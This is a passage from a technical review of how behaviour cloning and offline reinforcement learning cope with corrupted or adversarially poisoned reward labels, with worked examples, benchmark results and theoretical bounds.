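# Robustness of imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning to corrupted rewards

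## Background: the dataset, the learners and the kinds of reward corruption

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward. Usually it learns by trial and error, adjusting its choices according to the rewards it observes. Imitation learning and offline reinforcement learning instead learn from a fixed dataset that records what an earlier controller (a person, a hand-written program or another trained system) did in each situation. An imitation learner copies the recorded actions. An offline reinforcement learner also uses the reward recorded for each action to look for better behaviour than the dataset contains.

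The recorded rewards can be wrong because sensors fail, people who grade behaviour make mistakes, designers write reward formulas that measure the wrong thing, or an attacker edits the data. The damage depends on how the learner uses the rewards and on which situations and actions the dataset contains.

### The decision process and the dataset

Both kinds of learner work within the same mathematical model, the Markov decision process. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the textbook version: a set of states s, a set of actions a, a rule P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of each next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, and the trajectory has a return, the discounted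 sum of its rewards:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The goal is a policy with the highest expected return. The discount factor, γ, sets how much distant rewards matter. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away is weighted at about 37% of an immediate one. The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on.

An offline dataset is a list of tuples (s, a, r, s′), where s is the state, a is the action taken there, r is the recorded reward, or reward label, and s′ is the next state. Reward corruption is any difference between the reward label and the true reward, whatever its cause. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that chose the recorded actions. The learner often does not know this policy and can only estimate it from how often each action occurs in each state.

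Levine and colleagues distinguish offline reinforcement learning from online and off-policy learning. An online learner updates on data that its current policy has just collected. An off-policy learner also reuses data from its earlier policies, but it keeps collecting more. An offline learner receives the dataset once, and nobody runs its policy until training is over. It therefore cannot correct a wrong reward label by repeating the action and observing the true reward.

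### Copying the data and improving on it

Behaviour cloning (BC) is the simplest form of imitation learning. It uses supervised learning to train a policy to assign high probability to the recorded action in each recorded state. Pandian and Baheri (2025), in *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, write the loss as the sum of −log π(a | s) over the recorded steps, which does not include the reward. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the learned policy approaches the behaviour policy, whether that policy is good or bad. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, observe that imitation can produce strong policies when the demonstrator was competent, but most imitation algorithms fail on poor trajectories.

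Offline reinforcement learning aims higher. If one recorded path runs from the entrance of a maze to its centre and another from the centre to the exit, a learner can join them into a route that nobody ever travelled. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, call this stitching. Many methods attempt it by learning a Q-function. The classic procedure, Q-learning, goes through the tuples and moves Q(s, a) towards the target

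r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over every action a′ available in the next state. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q.

Offline learners must stay near the data because of that maximum. It ranges over actions that the dataset may never contain in state s′. A neural network still estimates values for these actions, some of the estimates are too high by chance, and the maximum selects those. An online learner would try the overrated action, receive a lower reward than expected and correct its estimate. An offline learner can't try the action, so the error remains and feeds into the targets for other states.

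Fujimoto and colleagues, who named this extrapolation error, showed how severe it can be using DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a Q-function together with a policy that maximises it. They tested DDPG on hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two DDPG agents learned from identical records, but only one had collected them. The other did worse in every trial. In another experiment, they trained DDPG on a million steps of expert behaviour. It soon began choosing actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn.

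The usual remedies either constrain the learned policy to resemble the behaviour policy or estimate future rewards conservatively, according to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Both implement pessimism, which means assigning low value to states and actions that the dataset covers poorly. A simple version for small problems subtracts from each value a penalty proportional to 1/√n(s, a), where n(s, a) is the number of times action a occurs in state s in the dataset, so an action with 100 records carries a tenth of the penalty of an action with one. Coverage is the extent to which the data contain the states and actions a given policy would visit, and it determines which policies a pessimistic learner can consider.

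### The D4RL benchmark

Much of the experimental evidence comes from D4RL, a public collection of datasets from Fu and colleagues. Three of its simulated robots recur: hopper, the two-legged walker2d and the running halfcheetah. Each earns reward for moving forward quickly. Each robot has five types of dataset, all built around soft actor-critic, an online reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Dataset type | Where the recorded actions come from | Steps |
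|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial weights | 1 million |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | everything recorded during training, up to the medium level | about 100,000 to 200,000 in the first release |
| medium-expert | medium and expert data in equal parts | 2 million |
| expert | a policy trained to completion | 1 million |

*Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the medium policy as performing at about a third of the expert's level. The medium-replay data mix poor behaviour from early in training with better behaviour from later, so they contain many different actions for similar states.

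To compare tasks with different reward scales, Fu and colleagues convert returns into a normalised score:

100 × (score − random) / (expert − random).

A normalised score of 0 matches the return of an agent that acts uniformly at random, and 100 matches the expert's. In one set of tests, behaviour cloning on the medium hopper data earned a raw return of 923.5. The expert's return was 3,234.3 and the random agent's was about −20, which gives a normalised score of 29. Scores can fall below 0 or exceed 100. The reference values are the same for every type of dataset, as *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, so two policies that score 40 on the same task are equally good even if one learned from random data and the other from expert data.

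### Ways for a reward to be wrong

Researchers have tested quite different things under the heading of corrupted rewards, and the differences decide how to read their results.

Random noise alters some labels without regard to what they record. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Diverse Data Corruption*, drew 30% of the tuples at random and replaced their rewards with numbers drawn uniformly between −30 and 30. They chose so wide a range because offline methods tended to withstand small random errors. For scale, the hopper expert earns roughly 3 per step over a full episode of 1,000 steps. Noise of this kind partly averages out. Take labels of 0 and 1, each of which flips with probability p. The expected label is then

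p + (1 − 2p) × true reward.

The gap in expected reward between a good and a bad action shrinks, but the good action still has the higher expected reward as long as p is below one half. More records bring the observed average reward closer to the expected one.

Sign inversion turns rewards into penalties. Yang and colleagues multiply the reward by −1 on a random 30% of tuples. They call this their adversarial reward attack, although the tuples are not chosen for their effect. The average label for an action falls to 40% of its true value, and the order of the actions is again preserved. Pandian and Baheri invert only the positive rewards and raise the share of affected trajectories from 20% to 100%. At 100%, no recorded action has a positive label.

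Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and replaced every reward label in the dataset with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. Only the negated rewards carry any information about the task, and they carry all of it with the wrong sign.

A misdesigned reward is a fixed function of state and action, so every record of the same action in the same state has the same error. Suppose a designer rewards a walking robot for speed but forgets to penalize falls. Ten times as much data will then give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, because the errors don't average out. The dataset may also contain no inconsistency that would reveal the mistake.

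Finally, an attacker may alter a limited number of records but choose which ones. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves its theorems for an attacker who inspects all N clean tuples and may replace any εN of them with arbitrary ones. The freedom to choose matters more than the size of ε, because random noise at rate ε affects about that share of each action's records, whereas an attacker can use all εN changes on an action that is rare in the dataset and falsify every one of its reward labels. Reward poisoning is corruption chosen deliberately to make the learner adopt a bad policy.

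### Corrupted states and actions are a separate matter

The other parts of the tuple can be corrupted too. Yang and colleagues corrupt states, actions and next states one at a time. They either add random noise of up to one standard deviation in each dimension or search for the change that most lowers the value given by a previously trained Q-function. When the data consist of whole trajectories, the next state in one record is the state in the following record. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts only states, actions and rewards as independent elements.

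Comparisons with imitation learning need to separate reward corruption from corruption of states or actions, because behaviour cloning (BC) uses states and actions but not rewards. In Yang and colleagues' tests on halfcheetah, BC scored 35.8 with corrupted rewards and 14.0 with adversarially corrupted actions. "Robust to data corruption" is therefore too broad a description of any method.

Some newer work bears only indirectly on corrupted rewards because it doesn't isolate their effect. *ADG* (2025) uses the same 30% corruption rate as Yang and colleagues but corrupts either the states alone or states, actions and rewards together. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) reports that corrupted observations and mixed corruption significantly reduce the performance of implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline method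 that learns values and then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones.

### Degradation and true score

There are two ways to measure how well a method copes. The true score is the performance of the learned policy by the true reward. D4RL's normalised score is of this type provided the experimenter tests the policy in a simulator with the correct reward, whatever the training labels were. Degradation is the fall in a method's true score relative to its own score on clean data:

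100 × (clean score − corrupted score) / clean score.

Pandian and Baheri plot the complement, which they call performance retention.

Degradation and true score can rank methods in opposite orders, because degradation measures how much of its clean score a method loses, not how high that score was. A policy that ignores its data has zero degradation but is useless. Yang and colleagues tested BC and IQL on the three robots with medium-replay data, randomly corrupting each element of the tuple in turn. BC lost 0.4% of its clean score and IQL lost 31.2%, but BC's average true score was 23.7, against 43.6 for IQL. In the tests with corrupted rewards alone, the gap was wider, with averages of 23.8 for BC and 59.1 for IQL.

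If BC scores 24 regardless of the rewards, a method that scores 70 on clean data stays ahead until it loses about 66% of its score. Rankings can change as corruption grows. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) gives an example from the newer OGBench benchmark, with random actions replacing recorded ones. On a maze task, ReBRAC scored higher at mild corruption, but the paper's own method declined more slowly and scored higher when 40% of the actions were random.

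The method that uses rewards does not always get the higher true score, either. Xu and colleagues tested on small datasets, including a tenth of the D4RL robot trajectories and a hundredth of those for a simulated hand. With randomly corrupted rewards, BC averaged 38.9, while Robust IQL, a version of IQL that Yang and colleagues built to resist corruption, averaged 34.7. Someone choosing a policy to deploy needs the true score, but degradation is still useful to them because they seldom know how corrupt the labels are and may want to know how far the score could fall.

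### One state, 100 records

A very small dataset with one state and two actions illustrates how the corruptions differ. Action A appears in 90 records and has a true reward of 1, while action B appears in 10 records and has a true reward of 0. The behaviour policy chooses A with probability 0.9. Each episode lasts one step, so an action's Q-value is its expected reward.

We corrupt the labels in three ways. In the first, each label flips between 0 and 1 independently with probability 0.3. In the second, an attacker flips all 10 of B's labels and one of A's. In the third, every label flips.

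| Corruption | Labels changed | Average label of A | Average label of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| random flips, probability 0.3 | about 30 | about 0.70 | about 0.30 |
| 11 chosen flips | 11 | 0.989 | 1 |
| all labels inverted | 100 | 0 | 1 |

Random flips change nearly three times as many labels as the attacker does, but A still looks better than B on average. The averages vary between draws of the noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 for A and 0.14 for B, which has only 10 labels. The attacker needs to change only 11% of the records to put B ahead. Ten flips raise B's average to 1, which ties it with A, and the eleventh lowers A's average to 89/90. B then leads by only about 0.011, so the harm depends on how sharply a learner responds to small differences in value.

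A policy's true score here is the probability that it chooses A. The behaviour policy scores 0.9, a policy that always chooses A scores 1, and a policy that always chooses B scores 0.

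## Behaviour cloning: why reward labels cannot change it, and what that costs

On the one-state dataset, BC has only one number to learn, the probability p of choosing action A. Its loss over the 100 records is

−90 log p − 10 log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.9. The formula contains no reward labels. Random flips, the attacker's 11 flips and the full inversion therefore all leave the clone at p = 0.9, with a true score of 0.9. A learner that compared the average labels would always choose A on clean data and score 1. Ignoring the rewards costs the clone 0.1 here, and on other data it can cost much more.

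### The independence argument

Averaged over N recorded pairs, BC's loss is the negative log-likelihood

L(π) = −(1/N) Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ).

Write β for the behaviour policy. With unlimited data, the loss at a single state s is the expected value of −log π(a | s) when β chooses the action a, and it splits into two parts:

expected loss at s = entropy of β(· | s) + KL(β(· | s) ‖ π(· | s)).

The expected BC loss is the sum of the behaviour policy β's entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between β and the learned policy π. The entropy measures how random β is, and the learner can't change it. The divergence measures how far π is from β and equals zero only when they match, so BC approaches β as the dataset grows. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) minimise this same loss in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, using trajectories that contain no rewards and allowing the demonstrator to be any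 policy.

Given the recorded states and actions, the learned policy is statistically independent of the reward labels. Training involves some randomness, such as the network's initial weights and the order of the records, but none of it depends on the labels. With the same random seed, two datasets that differ only in their rewards produce networks with identical weights. This holds for any amount of corruption from any source, without any assumption about coverage. It also holds if the learner minimises the squared error between its own action and the recorded one, a common choice for robots, because that loss has no reward term.

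If a benchmark table lists different BC scores for a clean dataset and a copy with corrupted rewards, the difference comes from random seeds and test episodes. Its size gives a rough idea of how much noise to expect in the other rows.

The argument takes the states and actions as given, although rewards may have influenced them earlier, for instance if they were used to train the demonstrator. It also applies only to losses that don't use the rewards. Pandian and Baheri propose a variant of BC that weights each trajectory by the output of a discriminator, a classifier trained to distinguish a small set of verified trajectories from the main dataset. Their definition of a trajectory includes its rewards, so if the discriminator receives them, a false label can change a trajectory's weight and therefore the policy. They describe BC algorithms as "less affected" by reward signals, but plain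 BC is not affected at all.

### The behaviour policy as a ceiling

Let J(π) be the expected true return of a policy and π* the best policy. The clone π̂ falls short of π* by

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − J(β)] + [J(β) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is the gap between the best policy and the behaviour policy β. The second is the imitation error, the return lost because the clone reproduces β imperfectly.

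Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, bound both for problems with finitely many states in which no trajectory returns more than 1. Their clone copies the observed action frequencies in states it has seen and acts at random elsewhere. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, its shortfall is at most

(C* − 1)H + |S|H/N,

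where |S| is the number of states and H = 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter. C* compares how often the best policy visits a state and action with how often the pair occurs in the data, and takes the largest such ratio. It equals 1 when the best policy produced the data.

Only the second term contains N, so more data shrinks only that term, by making the clone a more faithful copy of the same behaviour. In the one-state example, H = 1 and C* = 1/0.9, so the first term is about 0.11, close to the actual gap of 0.1. With 10,000 records in the same proportions, the second term would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 and the first would not change.

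The ceiling is approximate, because a clone can deviate from its demonstrator in a way that happens to improve its score. For example, a clone that always takes its most probable action, instead of sampling from its probabilities, chooses A every time and scores 1. This works only because most of the records contain A, the better action. If 90 of the 100 records had contained B, the same rule would have scored 0, and correct reward labels would not have helped.

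### Imitation error over long tasks

The second bracket can grow quickly with the length of the task. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed why in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Supervised learning normally assumes that training and test inputs come from the same distribution, but a policy's actions determine the states it meets next. After one mistake, a clone may be in a state that the demonstrator never visited, where it has no demonstration to copy and is likely to make another mistake.

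Suppose a task lasts 100 steps, each worth a reward of 1, and the clone errs with probability 0.001 per step while it is still on the demonstrator's path. If it recovers from every error and loses only that step's reward, it loses about 0.1 per episode. If the first error forfeits the reward for the rest of the episode, it loses about 5. Doubling the length to 200 steps raises these losses to about 0.2 and 19. In general, the worst-case loss grows with the square of the number of steps. Ross and Bagnell addressed this by training over several rounds of interaction, gradually replacing the expert's policy with the learned one. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot do this because it cannot interact with the environment.

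Foster and colleagues showed that this quadratic growth, for many years the standard theoretical objection to BC, is often too pessimistic. Their argument is simplest for a deterministic demonstrator. If the demonstrator and the clone start in the same state and face the same chance events, their trajectories are identical until they first choose different actions. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is in control. A clone that matches the demonstrator at every step on 99% of the demonstrator's trajectories will also do so on 99% of its own, so it can lose at most 1% of the maximum return, however long the episode is.

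The older proof, in effect, combines two worst cases that exclude each other. For a given number of demonstrations, the error rate per step is highest when the mistakes are bunched in a few trajectories, where the clone is wrong nearly all the time. Mistakes do the most damage when they are scattered one to a trajectory, because each can then ruin an episode that would otherwise have gone well. Foster and colleagues avoid the combination by measuring error over whole trajectories. With n demonstrations, a finite set Π of candidate policies and returns between 0 and R, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the shortfall is at most

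8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The number of steps matters only through its effect on R. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals the number of steps, so the growth is linear.

The result requires Π to contain the demonstrator's policy, and the size of Π must not grow with the length of the task, as it does when the learner fits a separate policy for every step. If the demonstrator's policy is stochastic, the error falls only as 1/√n, and with rewards at every step the number of demonstrations needed for a fixed shortfall can again grow quadratically with the length of the task. This matters for offline reinforcement learning because many of its datasets come from noisy policies or mixtures of policies.

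Foster and colleagues also varied the length of the task from 50 to 500 steps in walker2d and in the Atari game Beamrider. The clone's shortfall, as a share of the expert's return, barely changed in walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider. It grew in a task where a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences require a more complicated policy.

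Errors can still compound when actions are continuous. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out that the proof of Foster and colleagues requires the clone to match the demonstrator's actions exactly most of the time. That is reasonable for button presses but not for motor torques, where a deterministic clone will always be off by some small amount. They construct control problems in which disturbances die away by themselves and the expert is smooth and deterministic, yet the clone's error in use exceeds its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. In these problems the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and a smooth policy that imitates the expert well will destabilise one of them.

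Correct rewards would not remove this difficulty. The lower bound depends on the form of the learned policy, not on the algorithm that produced it, and Simchowitz and colleagues state that it covers offline reinforcement learning that uses only expert data. Changing the policy or the data can help. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that predicting sufficiently long sequences of actions, and executing each sequence without observing the state again, prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without feedback. For systems that are not, they add noise to the expert's actions during data collection so that the dataset includes examples of the expert recovering.

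The exponential growth is a worst case. Walker2d also has continuous actions, but the clones that Foster and colleagues trained on it did not get worse as the task grew longer. The theory implies that imitation error can be severe in some control systems, but it doesn't predict how large the error will be on a particular robot.

### When clean rewards are worth using

BC's performance ceiling matters only if using the rewards could have produced a better policy. Kumar and colleagues found that, even with correct rewards, offline reinforcement learning has no advantage over BC on data from an optimal expert, unless further assumptions are made about the task. Both methods fail in states that the dataset does not contain, and rewards recorded elsewhere provide no information about those states. Offline reinforcement learning can do better than BC in three circumstances.

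Some tasks have only a few critical states, where the choice of action matters a lot. A robot crossing a wide room can take many routes, but it must steer precisely through the doorway. A learner with correct rewards can learn that many actions are good enough in the open room, whereas a clone tries to reproduce the expert's exact choices everywhere. Kumar and colleagues prove that one offline method has an advantage over cloning when a trajectory contains about one critical state on average. Their proof assumes a simplified setting where the data cover every state and action.

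Offline reinforcement learning also has an advantage when starting conditions change between data collection and deployment. It has an advantage with noisy data on long tasks too, provided the dataset still contains the states and actions that the best policy would visit often. In that case, the bound for offline reinforcement learning on noisy data grows with √H, while the bound for BC grows with H even if BC learns from the same amount of expert data. Noisy data include examples of what happens after a mistake, and the rewards indicate which recorded actions to avoid.

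The experiments used conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that lowers its value estimates for actions outside the data. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| Task | BC, expert data | CQL, expert data, untuned | CQL, expert data, tuned | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robot arm: open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| robot arm: close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
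| robot arm: pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |
| medium maze, four-legged robot | 53.2 | 20.8 | 55.9 | – |
| large maze, four-legged robot | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | – |
| simulated hand opening a door | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 | – |

The largest gains came from noisy data, which supports the theory. On expert data, untuned CQL lost to BC on five of the six tasks, and even tuned CQL lost on two. Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL without extra trials in the simulator but reported BC's best checkpoint from training, which favoured BC. However, they chose CQL's regularisation partly by inspecting its Q-values, which inherit errors from the reward labels. The tuned results therefore depend on correct rewards both in training and in the choice of settings.

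Later theoretical results, including that of Simchowitz and colleagues, also show that rewards add little to pure expert data in the worst case. Foster and colleagues construct a family of two-step problems in which the dataset also records, for every state the expert visited, exactly how much worse each alternative action would have been. An offline learner restricted to the given set of policies still needs as many demonstrations as it would without this information.

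The case for using rewards is strongest when the behaviour policy is mediocre or noisy and the dataset is varied. With a competent demonstrator, BC loses little performance by ignoring rewards, which is also what makes it immune to reward corruption.

### Corrupted actions and Robust Behavior Cloning

Behaviour cloning's independence from reward labels does not protect it when the recorded states or actions are wrong. Suppose someone changes the recorded action from A to B in 20 of A's 90 records. The clone now chooses A with probability 0.7, and its true score falls from 0.9 to 0.7, a loss of 0.01 per falsified record.

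Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, designed a version of BC for this problem. They assume that an expert produced the data and that an adversary then replaced a fraction ε of the state-action pairs, with ε below one half, by anything at all. Ordinary BC averages the loss over all pairs, so a few extreme ones can pull the average a long way. Robust Behavior Cloning replaces the average with a median of means, a standard tool of robust statistics:

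1. Split the pairs at random into batches of at most 1/(3ε) pairs.
2. Compute the average negative log-likelihood within each batch.
3. Take the median of these averages and choose the policy that makes it small.

The batch size ensures that most batches contain no false pairs. With 60,000 pairs and ε = 0.1, the adversary controls 6,000 pairs and each batch holds three. Even if every false pair lands in a different batch, 14,000 of the 20,000 batches remain clean, so false pairs cannot push the median outside the range of the clean batches' values. The batch-size rule also limits ε to 1/3 rather than one half, because above 1/3 a batch would have to contain less than one pair.

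Here the 10 B records in the original one-state dataset count as the corruption. If 99 of the records are split into 33 batches of three, at least 23 batches contain only A, so the median loss is −log p, which is smallest at p = 1. The method therefore always chooses A and scores 1, without using any rewards. With 90 records of B and 10 of A, it would always choose B. It follows the majority of the records, which is sensible if an expert produced them and harmful otherwise.

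For their theorem, Liu and colleagues use a more elaborate objective that compares two policies:

min over π, max over π′, of the median over batches of ℓⱼ(π) − ℓⱼ(π′),

where ℓⱼ is the average loss in batch j. The rival policy π′ does best by moving close to the expert, which forces π to do the same. In practice they reshuffle the batches at every step, find the one with the median difference, and use it to update both policies by gradient steps in opposite directions. This is a heuristic, since the objective is not convex in general and the updates may not reach its optimum.

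The guarantee bounds the expected squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's by a quantity of order

log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ,

where τ is the final value of the objective. The first term matches that of ordinary BC on clean data. But τ includes a part of order ε, which does not shrink as the dataset grows, as well as any error left by the optimisation. To convert distance into lost return, the theorem takes the square root and multiplies by 1/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99 that factor is 10,000. If τ is 0.01, the bound is about 1,000 before unknown constants, although a policy with rewards between 0 and 1 can't earn more than 100 in total. The theorem supports the claim that the learned policy resembles the expert's, but it says little about return on long tasks.

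The experiments are more encouraging. Liu and colleagues trained on 60,000 state-action pairs from expert policies for four simulated robots and corrupted up to 20% of the actions, either setting them to the limits of their range or drawing them at random. Robust Behavior Cloning stayed close to the expert's return throughout, while ordinary BC's return fell drastically. With 15% of the actions corrupted, increasing the dataset from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs did not raise ordinary BC to the expert's level, because the proportion of corrupted actions stayed the same. The robust version also did better than an earlier method that repeatedly gives less weight to actions that are unlikely under its current policy. That method can fail if corrupted actions gain a large weight early on.

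These tests used milder corruption than the theorem's adversary can apply. Liu and colleagues chose the corrupted records at random and left the states intact, and the uncorrupted majority always came from an expert.

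## Value learning: how a false reward spreads

A learner that estimates values uses the reward labels in every update, whereas behaviour cloning does not use them. One false label can therefore change the learner's choices even in states where all the labels are correct.

### One update with a false label

Suppose that in one record (s, a, r, s′) the label exceeds the true reward r by δ. Q-learning then moves Q(s, a) towards

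r + δ + γ max Q(s′, a′),

which is too high by δ. If the dataset has n records of action a in state s, the learner fits the average of their targets, so the false label raises Q(s, a) by δ/n. An action with a single record takes on the whole error.

The error then spreads to earlier states. Suppose Q(s, a) is too high by e and a has the highest estimate in s. The target for any action that leads to s includes the value of s, so the estimate for that action becomes too high by γe. The error k steps before s is γᵏe, so at γ = 0.99 about 90% of it remains after 10 steps. An action that leads to s only half the time picks up half as much error.

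For example, a robot might face a fork between two corridors, each with a reward at the end, ten steps away. The true reward is 1 on the left and 0.8 on the right, but the label on the right is 1.3. Although every record at the fork is correct, the learner estimates 0.90 for turning left and 1.18 for turning right, so it turns right and collects 0.8.

Labels that are too high distort value estimates more than labels that are too low. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 1 more than the next best. Overrating the second action by 5 makes it look like the best and raises the state's value by 4. Underrating the best action by 5 lowers the state's value by only 1, because the learner switches to the second action. Errors that average zero across actions can therefore still push values upwards. Extrapolation error inflates values in the same way, but it comes from overrating actions missing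 from the dataset, whereas here the overrated action is in the dataset and its label supports the false estimate.

There is a limit to the damage if no label is wrong by more than δ. The estimated return of any policy is then wrong by at most

δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ).

The policy that looks best may be overrated by up to δ/(1 − γ) and the truly best policy underrated by as much, so the learner loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and labels accurate to within 0.01, the loss is at most 2, compared with a maximum possible return of 100. This limit is of little use for a dataset with a few very large errors.

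### The same error on every label

If every reward label is too high by the same δ and the task never ends, every value rises by δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. All policies gain the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

In practice the shift can still make learning harder. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a loop of three states with a reward of 3 on one of the three steps. At γ = 0.99 the states are worth 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The average reward of 1 per step contributes a constant 100 to each value, but only the differences between values, which are at most about 2, matter for choosing actions. Adding 1 to every label would double the constant without changing the differences, so an estimation error of 1% would be about as large as the biggest difference. In online experiments, Naik and colleagues found that standard methods learned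 much worse after a constant shift, while methods that subtracted an estimate of the average reward were unaffected.

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that, for an offline learner that uses neural networks, adding a constant to every reward also acts like changing the network's starting values. A Q-network usually starts with outputs near zero. If every label is 1 too high, training raises the values of recorded actions by about 100, while the values of actions missing from the dataset tend to stay lower. The effect resembles pessimism, and adding a positive constant improved several existing offline algorithms in the paper's tests. A negative constant makes the missing actions look attractive, which encourages useful exploration online but worsens extrapolation error offline.

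In a task that can end, adding a constant to every reward may mislead even a perfect learner, because longer episodes collect the constant more often. Suppose one route takes 5 steps and returns 10, and another takes 20 steps and returns 8 (without discounting). If every reward label is 0.2 too high, the routes appear to return 11 and 12, and the learner takes the worse one. More generally, De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) explain in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that a large enough constant rewards a policy for prolonging the episode if it is added, and for ending the episode as soon as possible if it is subtracted.

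They also explain which errors are harmless in both kinds of task. Choose any function Φ of the state, set it to zero at terminal states, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to each reward. Over an episode the discounted additions cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no policy can influence. Earlier work had proved that, without further assumptions about the task, no other addition to the reward is sure to preserve the best policy. A constant error of −b fits this form only if the last step of each episode has an error of −b/(1 − γ) instead. At γ = 0.99 that is 100 times as large, and a sensor with a fixed offset would not produce it.

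### Uneven errors in the one-state example

A value learner always takes the action with the higher average label. In the dataset with 90 records of action A and 10 of action B, under random flips at probability 0.3, it picks A in more than 99% of draws and scores 1, against BC's 0.9. The attacker's 11 chosen flips put B ahead by only 0.011, but the learner's choice depends only on which average is higher, so it picks B and scores 0. Full inversion has the same result. A method that responded gradually to differences in value would lose much less to the 11 flips, but not to full inversion, where B leads by 1.

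### How much damage an attacker can force

The one-state attack works because action B is rare, and every dataset has a rarest action. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a lower bound that applies to every algorithm when an attacker may replace a fraction ε of the records. They study tasks with a fixed episode length H, in which the expected reward and the next-state probabilities are linear in d known features of the state and action. A table with a separate entry for each state-action pair is the special case in which d is the number of pairs.

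They prove that no algorithm can guarantee, with probability above 1/4, a policy whose shortfall is smaller than order dHε. This holds even if the attacker alters only rewards and the learner chooses in advance how often each state-action pair appears in the dataset.

The proof uses the pigeonhole principle. With 50 state-action pairs, the rarest makes up at most 2% of the records, so an attacker who controls 1% of the records can falsify half of that pair's labels and raise its average by 0.5. If the pair's true expected reward is 0.3 and another pair's is 0.55, the attack raises the rare pair's average to 0.8. The same data could come from a rare pair whose true expected reward is 0.8, with no false labels. A learner that assumes either value loses 0.25 per step if the other is correct, or 0.25H over an episode, which is a quarter of the largest possible return. Random corruption of 1%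 of the labels would move the rare pair's expected average by at most 0.01.

A larger dataset does not help, because the number of records the attacker can corrupt grows with it. More careful statistics does not help either, because the two explanations produce the same data. Once d reaches about 1/ε, or 100 pairs at 1% corruption, the bound rules out any useful worst-case guarantee. Robust methods for estimating a single mean or regression avoid this problem because their error does not grow with the number of dimensions. Offline reinforcement learning has to estimate many means from one pool of records, and the attacker can concentrate all the corruption on one of them.

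The known lower bound for online learners is smaller. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) considers an attacker who knows the task and the algorithm and observes every interaction. This attacker can force a loss of order ε/(1 − γ) by making one task look like another when no single policy is good for both. The bound does not depend on the number of state-action pairs, but Zhang and colleagues note that nobody has shown that online learners can achieve it without extra information.

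### What robust regression can guarantee

Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm, Robust Least-Squares Value Iteration, that comes close to the lower bound in some respects. It works backwards from the end of the episode:

1. Split the records at random into H groups, one for each step, and set the value after the last step to zero.
2. For the current step, form the target for each record by adding its reward label to the estimated value of its next state.
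3. Fit the targets to the features with a regression method designed for data in which a fraction ε is false.
4. If coverage is incomplete, subtract a penalty from the fitted values. Then clip them to the range that the remaining steps allow.
5. Choose the action with the highest result in each state, and move one step earlier.

Step 3 matters because a single record can shift an ordinary least squares fit by any amount. If one of 100 labels is 10,000 and the rest are near 0.5, the average is about 100. A median of means, which Robust Behavior Cloning applies to actions, would hardly change. The regression in step 3 offers similar protection when many states share features.

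The guarantee depends on coverage. In the favourable case, the dataset covers every direction of the feature space, and a number ξ measures how well it covers the worst one. In a table, ξ is simply the share of records that belong to the rarest pair. The shortfall then consists of an error that shrinks as the dataset grows and a corruption term of order

(σ + H)H²ε/ξ,

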